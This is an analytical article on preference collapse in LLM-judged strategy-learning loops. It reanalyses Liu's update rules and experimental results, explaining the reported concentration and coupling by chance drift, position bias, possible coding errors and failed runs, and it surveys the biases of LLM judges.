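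Semantic diversity measures how much a model's outputs vary in meaning, rather than wording. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) measured it in stories that models wrote from the opening "Once upon a time". The paper labelled each story by attributes such as location and calculated the entropy of the labels, so two differently worded stories set in the same forest counted as the same for location. Instruction-tuned models had much lower semantic diversity than untuned ones, and for most ways of prompting, the larger tuned models were less diverse than the smaller ones. This method can detect only what the labels cover. If they recorded only the subject, a model that put every answer in a numbered list would still look diverse as long as its subjects varied.

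For tasks with right answers, researchers can measure whether a model benefits from trying again. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and researchers average this over problems. Suppose one model has an even chance of solving each problem in a test, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 50% on a single attempt. With ten attempts, the first scores 99.9% and the second still scores 50%, because it keeps failing on the same problems. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), a study of 13 models from the openly released Olmo 3 family, names lower gains from repeated sampling as one cost of lost diversity.

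Pass@k can't be used for tasks such as writing a letter of condolence, because there is no right answer to check. It also doesn't measure variety that doesn't help to solve problems, so a model with one reliable method can score as well as a model with five. Where answers are easy to guess, a model can get a high score without real ability. For example, a model that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions scores about 99.9% with ten attempts per question.

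## How the update rule concentrates strategies, even with a random judge

In the protocol paper *EPC*, the update is an addition. After a win, the agent adds 0.08 to the weight of the strategy it drew. After a loss, it subtracts 0.04. It then divides all the weights by their new total, which is 1.08 after a win and 0.96 after a loss. A drawn strategy with weight $w$ therefore moves to

$$w' = \frac{w+0.08}{1.08} \;\text{ after a win, or }\; w' = \frac{w-0.04}{0.96} \;\text{ after a loss.}$$

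With eleven strategies, each weight starts at 1/11, or 0.091. If the agent draws the same strategy in the first three rounds and it wins each time, its weight rises to 0.158, then 0.221, then 0.278, about three times its starting value.

A win raises the weight by 7.4% of its distance from 1, and a loss lowers it by 4.2% of that distance. Both steps therefore shrink as the weight grows.

| Weight before | After a win | After a loss |
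|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 0.093 | 0.001 |
| 0.091 | 0.158 | 0.053 |
| 0.300 | 0.352 | 0.271 |
| 0.500 | 0.537 | 0.479 |
| 0.900 | 0.907 | 0.896 |

A loss lowers the weight of a strategy at 90% by less than half a percentage point, but it cuts the weight of a strategy at the starting level almost in half. A weight of 0.02 would become negative after a loss, so the protocol sets a minimum of 0.001.

A mistaken win takes a strategy from 0.091 to 0.158, and two losses are then needed to bring it back to about where it started. This contradicts *EPC*'s defence of the unequal steps, which is that verdicts are noisy, so the agent should correct mistaken rewards more aggressively than missed ones.

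### The average motion of the weights

Let $p_i$ be the win rate of strategy $i$ against the baseline. When the agent draws strategy $i$, the weight changes on average by $g_i(1-w_i)$, where

$$g_i = 0.0741\,p_i - 0.0417\,(1-p_i) = 0.1157\,p_i - 0.0417$$

is the strategy's growth rate. When the agent draws some other strategy $j$, the rescaling changes $w_i$ by $-g_j w_i$ on average. The agent draws each strategy with a probability equal to its weight, so the expected change in one round is

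$$w_i g_i(1-w_i) - w_i\sum_{j\neq i} w_j g_j = w_i\,(g_i - \bar g)$$

where $\bar g$ is the average growth rate, weighted by the strategies' weights. This is the replicator equation, which biologists use for the spread of types in a population. A type grows in proportion to how common it already is, multiplied by how far its growth rate exceeds the average.

The constant 0.0417 cancels, which leaves $0.1157\,w_i(p_i - \bar p)$, so win rates affect the average motion only through their differences. For example, the protocol's prompt always puts the drawn strategy's answer first, but a bias towards the first answer would not change the average motion if it raised every win rate equally.

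In *Calibrating the Evaluator*, Liu states that a strategy will gain weight if it wins more than 33% of its comparisons. At that rate, the average addition of 0.08 for a win and the average subtraction of 0.04 for a loss balance, but the calculation omits the effect of drawing other strategies. If all eleven strategies won 45% of the time, they couldn't all gain weight, because the weights sum to one. A strategy gains weight on average only if its win rate is above the weighted average for all strategies.

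In the example of the agent with five ways of answering, numbered steps win 50% of their comparisons and the other formats each win 45%. The average win rate starts at 46%, so the share of numbered steps grows by about 0.09 percentage points a round, while each of the others loses about 0.02. The average rises as numbered steps become more common, but it stays below 50% while any other format remains. On this average path, the strategy with the highest win rate eventually takes over, however small its lead.

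Concentration can take a long time. Each round multiplies the ratio of strategy $i$'s weight to strategy $j$'s by $e^{0.1157\,(p_i-p_j)}$, so a 10-point lead in win rate increases the ratio by a factor of about 1.4 over 30 rounds. If one of eleven strategies wins 60% of the time and the others 50%, its share of the weight rises from 9.1% to about 12% after 30 rounds, 24% after 100, 50% after 200 and 91% after 400. In the five-format example, the numbered steps would need about 240 rounds to reach half the weight and 620 to reach 90%.

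The unequal steps contribute little to this. If wins and losses both moved the weight by 0.06, the constant would be 0.1204 instead of 0.1157. Consistent with this, Liu found strong coupling in both versions after running each five times on the same release of GPT-4o.

### Older learning rules of the same kind

Psychologists were using rules like this in the 1950s. In *A Stochastic Model with Applications to Learning*, Bush and Mosteller (1953) described learning as a series of events that each apply a linear transformation to the probabilities of two alternatives. They applied the model to experiments, including some with rats in a T-shaped maze and dogs learning to avoid something unpleasant. Liu's additive rule is also linear, apart from the minimum weight.

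Cross's *A Stochastic Learning Model of Economic Behavior* (1973) brought this kind of learning into economics, using it to model firms adjusting to a market. In Cross learning, as it is now called, the probability of the chosen action moves a fraction of the remaining distance towards 1. That fraction equals the reward, and the other probabilities shrink so that the total stays 1. In Liu's loop, a win is a Cross step with a reward of 0.074, and a loss is one with a reward of −0.042.

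In *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, Börgers and Sarin (1997) later proved that a learning model of this family converges, in a continuous-time limit, to the replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology. They presented the result as a non-biological interpretation of evolutionary game theory. In the games they studied, the value of an action can depend on what other players do. But Liu's agent always faces the same baseline, so if the judge and the executor stay the same, each strategy has a fixed win rate and the average path is easy to calculate.

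*Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) states the result for Cross learning in the limit as the step size goes to zero. With tiny steps, the agent needs so many rounds to move any distance that the luck of individual verdicts averages out. Liu's steps are large and each phase has only 16 to 50 rounds, so the average path is a poor guide to any one run. *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (2011) shows the difference by plotting one noisy learning run over the smooth replicator flow.

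### A judge that flips a coin

If the judge picks winners at random, every strategy wins half its comparisons. No win rate is above average, so no weight tends to rise or fall, even a favourite's. For example, a strategy with a weight of 0.3 gains 1.1 points on average in the 30% of rounds when the agent draws it and loses 0.5 points on average in the other 70%, so the gains and losses cancel.

However, each verdict still moves the weights, and the moves accumulate. In one round, the average squared change in a strategy's weight is $0.0036\,w_i(1-w_i)$, where 0.0036 is the average of 0.0741² and 0.0417². Because the expected change is zero, the expected Herfindahl index $H$ rises by the sum of these squared changes:

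$$\mathbb{E}[H'] = H + 0.0036\,(1-H)$$

The quantity $1-H$ is the chance that the agent picks different strategies for two tasks. With a coin-flip judge, it shrinks by an average of 0.36% a round, and half of it is gone after about 190 rounds. Since $\mathrm{PCI}^2 = 11H - 1$ for eleven strategies, starting from equal weights gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{PCI}^2] = 10\,\big(1 - 0.99639^{\,t}\big)$$

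after $t$ rounds. The square root of this is the root-mean-square PCI, a kind of average that gives more influence to high values.

| Rounds | Expected Herfindahl index | Effective number of strategies | Root-mean-square PCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 11 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.14 | 7.0 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 0.18 | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| 60 | 0.27 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 0.56 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

These figures are derived from the printed rule and don't appear in Liu's papers. They ignore the minimum weight. Including it could only lower them, because a losing strategy with less than 4.1% of the weight can't give up the full four points. The overestimate should be small at first and grow as more strategies become rare, so the figure for 200 rounds is best read as an upper limit. The figure for 16 rounds is a root-mean-square, which is always a little above the ordinary average, so it agrees well with the average PCI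 of 0.716 from Liu's 200 coin-flip simulations.

According to *EPC*, the step sizes came from earlier work that had calibrated them to produce a PCI of about 0.5 to 1.5 within 30 rounds. A coin-flip judge produces a PCI of about 1.0 in that time, so a PCI in the intended range is not evidence that the judge prefers anything.

Biologists call this process genetic drift. In a population with $N$ copies of a gene and no natural selection, some variants become common by luck alone, and the chance that two randomly chosen copies differ shrinks by a fraction $1/N$ each generation. If each round of training counts as one generation, a shrinkage of 0.36% per round corresponds to about 277 copies.

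The changes also shrink as a weight approaches 0 or 1, where $w_i(1-w_i)$ is zero. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) makes this point about Cross learning, where a probability that reaches 0 or 1 stays there. A judge without preferences can therefore leave an agent with a single strategy, because random changes move a weight easily at middle values, but it tends to get stuck once it is near 0 or 1.

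*EPC* describes the minimum weight as a way of keeping every strategy selectable. But as printed, the minimum applies only to the strategy the agent has just drawn, and only before the rescaling. Suppose one strategy has 99% of the weight and the other ten have 0.1% each. Under a coin-flip judge, the favourite's wins and losses shrink the other weights by an average of 1.6% a round, and the minimum doesn't prevent this. The agent then has a better than even chance of never drawing any of the ten again. If the code instead applies the minimum to all the weights in every round, the agent has about a 1% chance of drawing one of the ten each round, and a single win would raise that strategy's weight to about 7.5%.

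### Telling a real lead from luck

After 30 rounds with a coin-flip judge, the standard deviation of each strategy's weight is about 9 percentage points. A true 10-point lead in win rate raises the weight by only about 3 points over the same period, so a single run provides very little evidence about a lead of that size. The leader's average weight would be two standard errors above an equal share after about 30 runs.

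Chance can also determine which strategy takes over. The average path always ends with the best strategy dominant, but a real agent may lose that strategy early. A standard approximation from population genetics, again ignoring the minimum weight, suggests that a strategy with a 10-point lead over ten equal rivals would take over in only about 40% of runs, compared with 9% if it had no lead. One of the worse strategies would take over in the other runs.

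Chance alone can also produce a high coupling coefficient. Suppose a coin-flip judge trains one agent for 30 rounds on visual tasks and another for 30 rounds on text followed by 30 on visual tasks. The two runs share only their starting weights. The expected squared distance between their final weights is $0.268 + 0.184 - 2/11$, or 0.271, where the first two numbers are the Herfindahl indices after 60 and 30 rounds. Dividing by 0.184 and taking the square root gives a coefficient of roughly 1.2, well above the protocol's threshold of 0.5 for substantial coupling. For real judges with strong coupling, most of the averages that Liu reports are between 0.7 and 1.3, and the highest, in *Calibrating the Evaluator*, is 1.58. A coefficient of about 1.2 doesn't require any preference to carry over from text to images, because two agents whose weights change at random also end up far apart.

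### Does the baseline have an advantage?

Under the additive rule with a coin-flip judge, the baseline, "step by step", wins half the time, like every other strategy, so its expected weight doesn't change. This contradicts Liu's warning in *Multimodal Evaluator Preference Collapse* that, because the agent can draw the baseline and wins count for more than losses, the baseline can drift upwards even when all the strategies are equally good.

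The update rule could concentrate weight on the baseline even with a random judge if the code compares the names of the strategies. The paper's formula records a win if the judge chose the strategy that the agent drew. When the agent draws the baseline, both answers come from the baseline, so comparing names would record a win whichever answer the judge chose. Under a coin-flip judge, the baseline would then climb to about 20% of the weight in 16 rounds. Code that compared the letters A and B would not have this problem.

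The distinction matters for the run in which "step by step" ended with 48.4% of the weight. Suppose GPT-4o always preferred "step by step" to every other strategy. If "step by step" won only half the rounds in which it met itself, its average weight after 16 rounds would still be only about 20%. If it also won all of those rounds, the average would be a little under 40%. So a strong preference by the judge isn't enough to explain the result, and either chance favoured "step by step" in this run or the baseline was beating itself more than half the time.

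### A printed rule that can't produce the published weights

All of this assumes the additive rule. *Multimodal Evaluator Preference Collapse* prints a different one, in which the agent multiplies the drawn strategy's weight by 1.08 after a win and by 0.96 after a loss, then rescales. *Calibrating the Evaluator* prints this same rule and presents it as the standard method. The step sizes have the same numerical values as in the additive rule, but here they are proportions of the current weight, so a win raises a weight of 0.091 by only 0.007 before rescaling, about a tenth of what the additive rule adds.

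Under the multiplicative rule, each win multiplies a strategy's odds, $w/(1-w)$, by 1.08. The starting odds are 0.1. No sequence of verdicts raises a weight faster than a win in every round, and after 16 wins in a row the odds are

$$0.1 \times 1.08^{16} = 0.343$$

which is a weight of 25.5%. Liu reports 48.4% after 16 rounds. Getting there would take about 29 straight wins.

Six of the published weights are also too low to reach in 16 rounds. A strategy that lost every round would still have 4.9% of the weight, and falling to the lowest published weight, 1.0%, would take more than 50 consecutive losses. The coin-flip judge's PCI is too high to reach in 16 rounds. It supposedly averaged 0.716, but even 16 straight wins for one strategy would give only 0.57. Under the multiplicative rule, a coin-flip judge would produce a PCI of about 0.07.

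The additive rule has no such difficulty. Eight straight wins would take a strategy to 51%, and 16 would take it to 73%. Liu's PCI figures also support the additive rule. They are 1.464 for visual tasks, which is also the overall figure, and 1.348 for text tasks. Undoing a single additive win for "step by step" in the published weights lowers the PCI from 1.464 to 1.348, while undoing a multiplicative win would lower it to 1.41. The rounds alternated between text and visual tasks, so the two figures may describe the same agent one round apart, in which case they are not evidence that visual tasks cause more collapse. The match isn't perfect, because one such win would move 4.1% of the weight and Liu reports a distance of 4.3% between the two sets of weights.

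The likeliest explanation is that the code used the additive rule and that two of the papers describe it wrongly. That would be an easy mistake to make, since multiplicative updates are common in this field. Liu calls the printed rule a special case of the multiplicative weights algorithm. One well-known version of that algorithm is Hedge, and *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2014) derives the replicator equation from it as the steps become small. But Hedge updates every strategy in every round, while Liu's agent updates only the one it drew. A common strategy therefore benefits twice, once because the agent draws it more often and again because each win adds more to a larger weight. For small steps, the average motion becomes

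$$w_i\Big(w_i h_i - \sum_j w_j^2 h_j\Big), \qquad h_i = 0.12\,p_i - 0.04$$

With a coin-flip judge, $h_i$ is 0.02 for every strategy, and any strategy whose weight is greater than the Herfindahl index tends to gain weight. The multiplicative rule therefore concentrates strategies much more slowly than the additive rule when weights start equal, but once a strategy has got ahead by chance, the multiplicative rule increases its weight further on average, while the additive rule does not.

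### Drawing strategies by softmax

The papers also disagree about how the agent draws a strategy. *EPC* and the main equations of *Multimodal Evaluator Preference Collapse* make the chance of drawing a strategy equal to its weight. The latter paper's step-by-step algorithm instead applies a softmax to the weights, which makes the chance of drawing strategy $i$

$$q_i = \frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_j e^{w_j}}$$

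These weights are already probabilities, whereas softmax normally turns arbitrary scores into probabilities. If the agent applied softmax to them, it would never be more than 2.72 times as likely to draw one strategy as another, because $e^{w}$ rises only from 1 to 2.72 as $w$ goes from 0 to 1. With the published weights, it would draw "step by step" 13% of the time rather than 48%. Even if "step by step" had all the weight, the agent would draw it only 21% of the time.

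This would nearly remove the self-reinforcement, since a strategy that gained weight would hardly be drawn more often. With a coin-flip judge, the expected change in a strategy's weight $w_i$ becomes $0.016\,(q_i - w_i)$, where $q_i$ is its chance of being drawn. A weight above $q_i$ tends to fall, and because the draws are close to even, the weights drift back towards equality. A strategy that won 60% of its comparisons while the others won 50% would settle at about 16% of the weight instead of taking over.

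The weights could still become very unequal if the judge strongly preferred the baseline. When most strategies win less than 36% of the time, the average growth rate is negative, and rescaling enlarges any lead the baseline has. But the agent would still use the other strategies for most of its tasks, so a high PCI would no longer mean that its behaviour had narrowed. Liu describes softmax sampling in *Contagion Networks* too, where an agent with five strategies could never draw its favourite more than about 40% of the time.

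## What the 2026 experiments on strategy collapse found

In Liu's main experiments, DeepSeek-chat wrote the answers and several models took turns as judge. Eight of the eleven strategies were meant for text and three for visual problems, such as "First construct a visual mental image, then reason from details". There were eight text tasks and eight visual ones. *EPC* lists explaining why the sky is blue and how a vaccine works among the text tasks, and explaining how to photograph a sunset and what makes a logo memorable among the visual ones.

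DeepSeek-chat received no images, so the visual tasks were text as well. Liu concedes that this is a significant weakness, since a strategy such as "visual grounding" means little without an image. In one later set of runs, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, received real photographs, but the executor still received only text. Most tasks on both lists call for a short explanation of a general topic, so a judge had little reason to treat the two lists differently.

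Liu measured how concentrated the weights became after 16 rounds that alternated between text and visual tasks. Liu also tested whether training on one kind of task affected the weights after training on the other kind. Most of these runs had 30 rounds per phase.

### Concentration after 16 rounds

| Judge | Runs | PCI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1.464 |
| DeepSeek-chat judging itself, earlier figure | not reported | 0.461 |
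| DeepSeek-chat judging itself, later figure | 10 | 0.741 ± 0.195 |
| Coin flip | 200 simulations | 0.716 ± 0.012 |

The GPT-4o figure is well above chance, and luck alone is unlikely to explain it. If the ±0.012 is a standard error, single coin-flip runs have a standard deviation of about 0.17. The variance formula from the additive rule gives about 0.22. These two values put GPT-4o's run 3.4 to 4.4 standard deviations above the coin-flip average, though the distribution's long upper tail makes that hard to convert into a probability.

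The self-evaluation figures don't support Liu's suggestion that a model judging its own answers preserves diversity. Liu based it on a figure of 0.461, which is lower than the coin-flip average, but the ten later runs in Liu's audit averaged 0.741, within half a standard error of the coin-flip average. Sixteen rounds are too few to rule out a modest preference, so the results show at most that DeepSeek-chat's verdicts concentrated the weights about as much as random ones would.

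The 0.461 figure is doubtful in other ways too. Liu describes it as a result for text-only tasks, so the headline claim that GPT-4o produces 3.2 times as much collapse compares different sets of tasks. The audit also lists 0.461 as the combined index for the same ten runs whose PCI was 0.741. The combined index adds a distance to an average of PCIs, so it should normally be larger than the PCI, and at least one of the two labels is probably wrong.

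### What happened in the GPT-4o run

Three strategies ended with the same printed weight, 0.060. If the code used the additive rule, the agent probably never drew these three, because rescaling multiplies the weights of all undrawn strategies by the same factor. Under that rule, nine wins and seven losses over the 16 rounds would leave an undrawn strategy at 0.0605, very close to the printed figure.

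Six strategies ended lower than that, so each must have lost at least once. Citing evidence ended at 0.192, so it must have won at least twice. Against other strategies, "step by step" therefore won six or seven times and lost about twice. This split favours "step by step", but a fair coin would produce one at least as uneven 18% to 29% of the time.

Most of the weight on "step by step", the favourite strategy, came from rounds in which both answers used it. Without any wins in those rounds, rescaling could have raised its weight to 17% at most, even if the other strategies had lost all 16 rounds. Reaching 48.4% takes at least four wins against itself, and the reconstruction suggests about seven. A verdict between two answers written under the same instruction can't show that GPT-4o prefers that instruction to another. Coin flips would rarely produce a run like this, but the unusual part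 is how often "step by step" beat itself.

Even less evidence supports Liu's finding that the three visual strategies were "nearly eliminated". Their combined weight fell from 27% to 9.1%. One of them is among the three strategies that the agent probably never drew, and the other two could have reached their final weights by losing two or three comparisons in total.

Liu offers several hypotheses for GPT-4o's high PCI, including that human raters trained it to favour structured answers, but says the experiment doesn't isolate a cause. The reconstruction suggests a more mundane cause, the way the judge received the answers.

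### The judge's prompt

The prompt printed in *EPC* names the strategy behind each answer and always puts the drawn strategy's answer first, whereas A. Liu's main paper says the two answers swapped places from round to round. Liu reports that GPT-4o sometimes chose A whatever the content, but argues that the alternation would have spread this effect evenly, so it couldn't explain the 48.4%. That argument fails if the experiment used the printed prompt. When the agent drew "step by step", the judge would have seen two answers with the same label and much the same style. A slight lean towards A would then have decided the round in favour of the drawn strategy, so "step by step" would have kept winning against itself. The coding error already described could also have produced this result, because the program compares strategy names and counts every such round as a win. Either explanation would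 fit the weights, and the raw verdicts would show which is right.

A fixed order also changes the chance level. If a judge always answers A, every drawn strategy wins, and each win moves the weights further than a loss does. After 16 rounds, the root-mean-square PCI would be about 0.92, compared with 0.75 for a coin flip. That is still well below 1.464, but a coin flip sets the chance level too low for a judge with a strong position bias.

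A preference measured with this prompt could be for a strategy, its name or the opening of an answer. A judge that reads "creative_leap" above one answer and "step_by_step" above the other can choose between the labels without weighing the answers, especially since it sees only the first 300 characters of each. For some strategies, this limit cuts off the part that distinguishes them. An answer written under "First give an answer, then critically review and revise" may not have reached the review by that point, and one that is supposed to combine several perspectives may still be on the first.

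### The coupling test

To find out whether preferences carry over between kinds of task, Liu trained each agent in four phases:

1. From equal weights, train on text tasks.
2. From equal weights, train on visual tasks.
3. From the weights of phase 1, train on visual tasks.
4. From the weights of phase 2, train on text tasks.

The text-to-visual coupling coefficient is the distance between the phase 2 and phase 3 weights, divided by the size of the phase 2 weights. Liu reasons that the two sets of weights should be close if earlier text training made no difference. The table combines the results of Liu's main paper and audit.

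| Judge | Runs at exactly zero | Text to visual | Visual to text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May | 0 of 8 | 1.176 | 1.089 |
| GPT-4o-mini, real images | 0 of 10 | 1.145 | 0.937 |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 0 of 8 | 1.059 | 1.008 |
| DashScope, 30 rounds | 1 of 10 | 1.082 | 1.069 |
| DashScope, 50 rounds | 7 of 10 | 0.273 | 0.341 |
| qwen-plus | 25 of 30 | 0.187 | 0.165 |
| GPT-4o, June | 8 of 8 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
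| GPT-4o, June, equal steps | 8 of 8 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepSeek-chat judging itself | 29 of 30 | 0.033 | 0.023 |

DashScope is Alibaba's platform for renting models. "Equal steps" means that a win and a loss each moved a weight by 0.06. Liu interprets the results to mean that judges from a different model family cause strong coupling, while self-evaluation gives "near-complete immunity".

The high figures are what chance would produce, since two agents trained on coin flips have a coefficient of about 1.21. The eight GPT-4o runs from May averaged 1.18 in the text-to-visual direction, with a standard error of about 0.13 and a range of 0.74 to 1.74.

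With a coin-flip judge, even two agents trained separately for 30 rounds on the same kind of task would have a coefficient of about 1.0. The distance mostly reflects which strategies the agent happened to draw early on. Liu compared the PCI with its value under a coin-flip judge but reports no such comparison for coupling, although the test suite described in *EPC* includes one and running it would cost nothing.

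A strong and consistent preference could lower the coefficient. Suppose a judge favours one strategy so strongly that, in every run and on every task, the strategy has 40% of the weight after 30 rounds and 70% after 60, with the rest divided equally among the others. The coefficient is then 0.71, because both agents have moved in the same direction. This may be relevant to some reruns in *EPC* with GPT-4o as judge, where the coefficient averaged 0.724 with a Qwen model as executor and 0.795 with answers capped at 500 tokens. Each setup had only five runs, but if these averages differ from chance at all, they are below it.

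Liu's variations on the experiment don't rule out chance either. Removing "step by step" from the list of strategies, with another Qwen model as judge, gave 1.038 and 1.077 over ten runs. Liu concludes that coupling is not an artefact of the fixed baseline. That may be right, but a coin-flip judge would give 1.18 with ten strategies. With equal steps for wins and losses, a coin-flip judge would still give 1.21.

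The strategy inversion that Liu reports has a similar explanation. In a single run with GPT-4o, text training favoured "synthesis" and visual training favoured "step by step". Each agent kept its favourite when it moved to the other kind of task, so "synthesis" then led on visual tasks and "step by step" on text. An agent with a coin-flip judge would often do the same, since its weights do not tend, on average, to return to equality. Liu calls the inversion robust in one passage but says in another that its direction did not replicate consistently.

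### The same-modality controls

The best evidence for real coupling is a control in which the kind of task stayed the same. Liu reports a JSD of 0.049 for text tasks followed by text tasks and 0.119 for visual tasks followed by visual tasks, apparently from three runs. When the kind of task changed, the JSD was mostly between 0.2 and 0.34. If that change is the only difference between these runs, it must have raised the JSD.

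That depends on the design, which Liu doesn't give. Using text in both places in the coupling formula means training an agent on text, continuing on text for another 30 rounds, and comparing the result with the weights from halfway through. This would compare an agent with an earlier version of itself, while the test with a change of task compares two agents that had no training rounds in common.

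With a coin-flip judge, the expected squared distance between an agent's weights and its own weights 30 rounds earlier is 0.084, which is 31% of the 0.271 for separately trained agents. JSD grows roughly in line with squared distance when distances are modest, so chance alone would make the control about a third of the main result. Liu's two controls have an average JSD of 0.084, between a quarter and two fifths of most of the JSDs for a change of task. If the controls compared an agent with its own earlier weights, these results are close to what chance would produce. If Liu instead trained a fresh agent on the same kind of task, chance would produce no reduction, and the controls would be evidence that the change of task matters.

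Stored weights would settle this, but Liu's audit and main paper contradict each other. According to the audit, nobody stored the weights from the May runs with GPT-4o, so their JSD is unavailable. The main paper reports a JSD of 0.316 for eight GPT-4o runs with the same coefficients and says it came from stored weights.

### Runs with a coupling of exactly zero

In 78 of the 122 runs in the table, the coefficient was exactly zero in both directions, and in most of the others it was close to 1. The 50-round DashScope average of 0.273, for example, comes from seven zeros and three runs that averaged 0.91. The low averages therefore reflect the number of zeros, since hardly any run was weakly coupled.

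A coefficient of zero means that an agent trained for 60 rounds has exactly the same weights as one trained separately for 30. Liu attributes the DashScope zeros to the agents having converged on a single strategy, which left nothing to carry over. But the agents don't have enough rounds to converge that fully. An agent that drew the same strategy and won 30 times in a row would have 91% of its weight on that strategy, and 50 wins would bring it to 98%. Even if one strategy won every round in every phase, the coefficient with 30 rounds per phase would be 0.09.

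Liu also suggests that DeepSeek-chat may be unable to tell its own answers apart. Such a judge must still pick a winner, and any verdict that reaches the agent changes the weights, however poor the judgement. The coefficient should be about 1.2 if the judge guesses, about 1.3 if it always picks A, and about 1.0 if it always picks B.

The simplest way to get a coefficient of zero is for no verdict to register in any of the four phases, because all the weights then stay equal and every distance between them is zero. In *EPC*'s protocol, replies other than A or B don't change the weights, so an error message or a blank reply would have this effect if the program treated it as a reply. The failure would have to last the whole run, because if verdicts had stopped only after phase 2, the coefficient would have measured the distance between two separately trained agents, which is about 1. Alternatively,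 the script may have recorded a zero for any run that failed. Liu reports no such failure for these runs, so this explanation is an inference from the arithmetic, but several details support it.

The clearest discrepancy is in the results for qwen-plus. Liu planned 30 repetitions, but the experiment stopped after seven because of unpaid charges on the account. Five of the seven gave non-zero coefficients, which averaged 1.119 in one direction and 0.988 in the other. Liu's audit nevertheless lists 30 repetitions, with averages of 0.187 and 0.165 and a zero rate of 83%. Five non-zero runs and 25 zeros would produce all three figures, but only two completed runs gave zero. The audit very likely counts the 23 runs that never took place as zeros too.

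Liu argues from these 30 runs that complex evaluation systems may commonly show strong coupling in small batches and almost none in large ones. If the extra runs didn't happen, the qwen-plus data contain no such pattern to explain.

The self-evaluation results look similar. The first of the 30 repetitions gave 0.996 and 0.683, close to what other judges produced, and the remaining 29 gave zero. A connection or account that failed after the first run is a more likely explanation than a preference that appeared once and then vanished. DeepSeek-chat could clearly produce usable verdicts, because its verdicts moved the weights in the ten runs with an average PCI of 0.741.

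Liu did discard a GPT-4o run from the same comparison of preferences with accuracy. It gave a PCI of 0.0, which the audit excludes as a "data artifact". A PCI of exactly zero means that the weights never moved, so Liu's program could evidently finish a run in which nothing registered and still save a number. By the same standard, the zeros in the coupling table should have been suspect too.

### Did GPT-4o change between May and June?

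The main finding of Liu's audit is based on the GPT-4o zeros. The eight runs in May averaged 1.176 and the eight in June gave zero, although Liu had checked that the procedure and the named version of the model (gpt-4o-2024-08-06) were the same. Liu calls a silent update by OpenAI the only plausible explanation and concludes that such measurements stay valid for only a few weeks. In a permutation test, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance was under 1 in 10,000. This is convincing evidence that the two batches differ, but it doesn't show why.

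On 27 June, the date on the audit, Liu ran GPT-4o again with five repetitions for each version of the update rule. The usual steps gave 1.254 and 0.948, and the equal steps gave 1.007 and 1.114, with no zeros. Liu took this to mean that the earlier zeros with equal steps were also due to OpenAI's update to the model. But the rerun casts doubt on that explanation, because if OpenAI had changed the model in a way that removed the coupling, it must have reversed the change by 27 June or served two versions under one name.

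The reruns also accessed GPT-4o through a different reseller, DMXAPI, instead of api2d, which the May and June batches had used. A fault at api2d, or with Liu's account there, would explain the zeros without any change to GPT-4o. Liu lists the rerun as a completed "official API replication", but DMXAPI is also a third-party service, and *EPC* acknowledges that nobody has repeated the GPT-4o measurements through OpenAI's own API.

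An update could still be responsible in a more limited way. If a new version had begun its replies with a sentence or two of explanation, the ten-token limit would have cut off each reply before the letter, and every round would have been a tie. The format of the replies would then have changed, but not GPT-4o's preferences. *EPC* requires researchers to report the share of ties, which would help to distinguish these explanations, but neither *EPC* nor the audit gives the share for June.

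The June zeros are poor evidence that GPT-4o's preferences changed. Proprietary models do change, though, so it is sensible to record a judge's version and date.

### Replications and code

No other group appears to have published a replication. *EPC*, an anonymous paper, describes its reference figures as coming from five independent studies, but it attributes them to Liu's work, and most of them match the audit. Liu's later study of calibrated judges again found strong coupling in its uncalibrated runs (0.924 and 1.580, over five repetitions). It is unclear which pair of models produced these figures, because the study's results list GLM5.2 as judge and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as executor, while its description of the set-up lists GPT-4o and DeepSeek-chat.

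Liu's main paper lists a public code repository but has only a placeholder for the archived copy's address. According to the audit, its code and data will be made public if a journal accepts it. The most useful part would be the log of verdicts, including how many registered in each run. It would show whether the zeros are failures, in what order the judge saw the answers, and how often "step by step" beat itself.

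Until someone checks those logs, the single GPT-4o run is the only good evidence of concentration beyond chance, and it doesn't establish that GPT-4o prefers "step by step" to other strategies. The coupling results are compatible with a judge that has no preferences. The experiments also give no reason to choose self-evaluation as a safeguard, though Liu recommends it because of the zeros.

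## Which biases of a judge favour one kind of answer

Liu's experiments don't establish that a judge's bias drove the agent towards one strategy, but other research has found that judges are biased. A bias can cause collapse only if it correlates with the strategy, because the average change in the weights depends on the differences between the strategies' win rates. For example, a bias towards lists favours a strategy that uses numbered steps. Mistakes unrelated to the strategy only add noise.

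### Position

Many judges favour the answer in a particular position, either first or second. Suppose a judge picks the first answer in 40% of pairs regardless of content, and decides the rest on content. If the program shuffles the order, a strategy that would otherwise win 60% of its comparisons wins 56%, while one that would win 50% still wins 50%. The bias cuts the first strategy's lead over 50% from 10 points to 6, whether that lead came from merit or from some other bias. Each verdict still changes the weights by the usual amount, so chance has more influence on which strategy prevails.

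If the drawn strategy always comes first, as in the *EPC* prompt, both win rates rise by another 20 points and the lead is still 6. A fixed order is more dangerous if the judge chooses by position mainly when it can't tell two answers apart. The position bias would then favour strategies whose answers resemble the baseline's. These would win nearly every time, while strategies with distinctive answers would win or lose on content.

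The order of the answers affects some models far more than others. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models compare answers of roughly equal quality in both orders. For pairs written by other models, they recorded how often the judge chose a designated answer both times. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, did so in 43.4% of pairs, and Meta's small Llama-3.2-3B in 0.7%. The designated answer was chosen arbitrarily, so doubling these figures gives the share of pairs in which the judge chose the same answer in both orders, about 87% and 1.4%. Assuming its replies were valid, Llama-3.2-3B chose almost entirely by position.

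### Length and format

An instruction to work step by step tends to produce longer answers with more lists, whatever the task. A judge biased towards length or lists would therefore give that strategy a consistent advantage.

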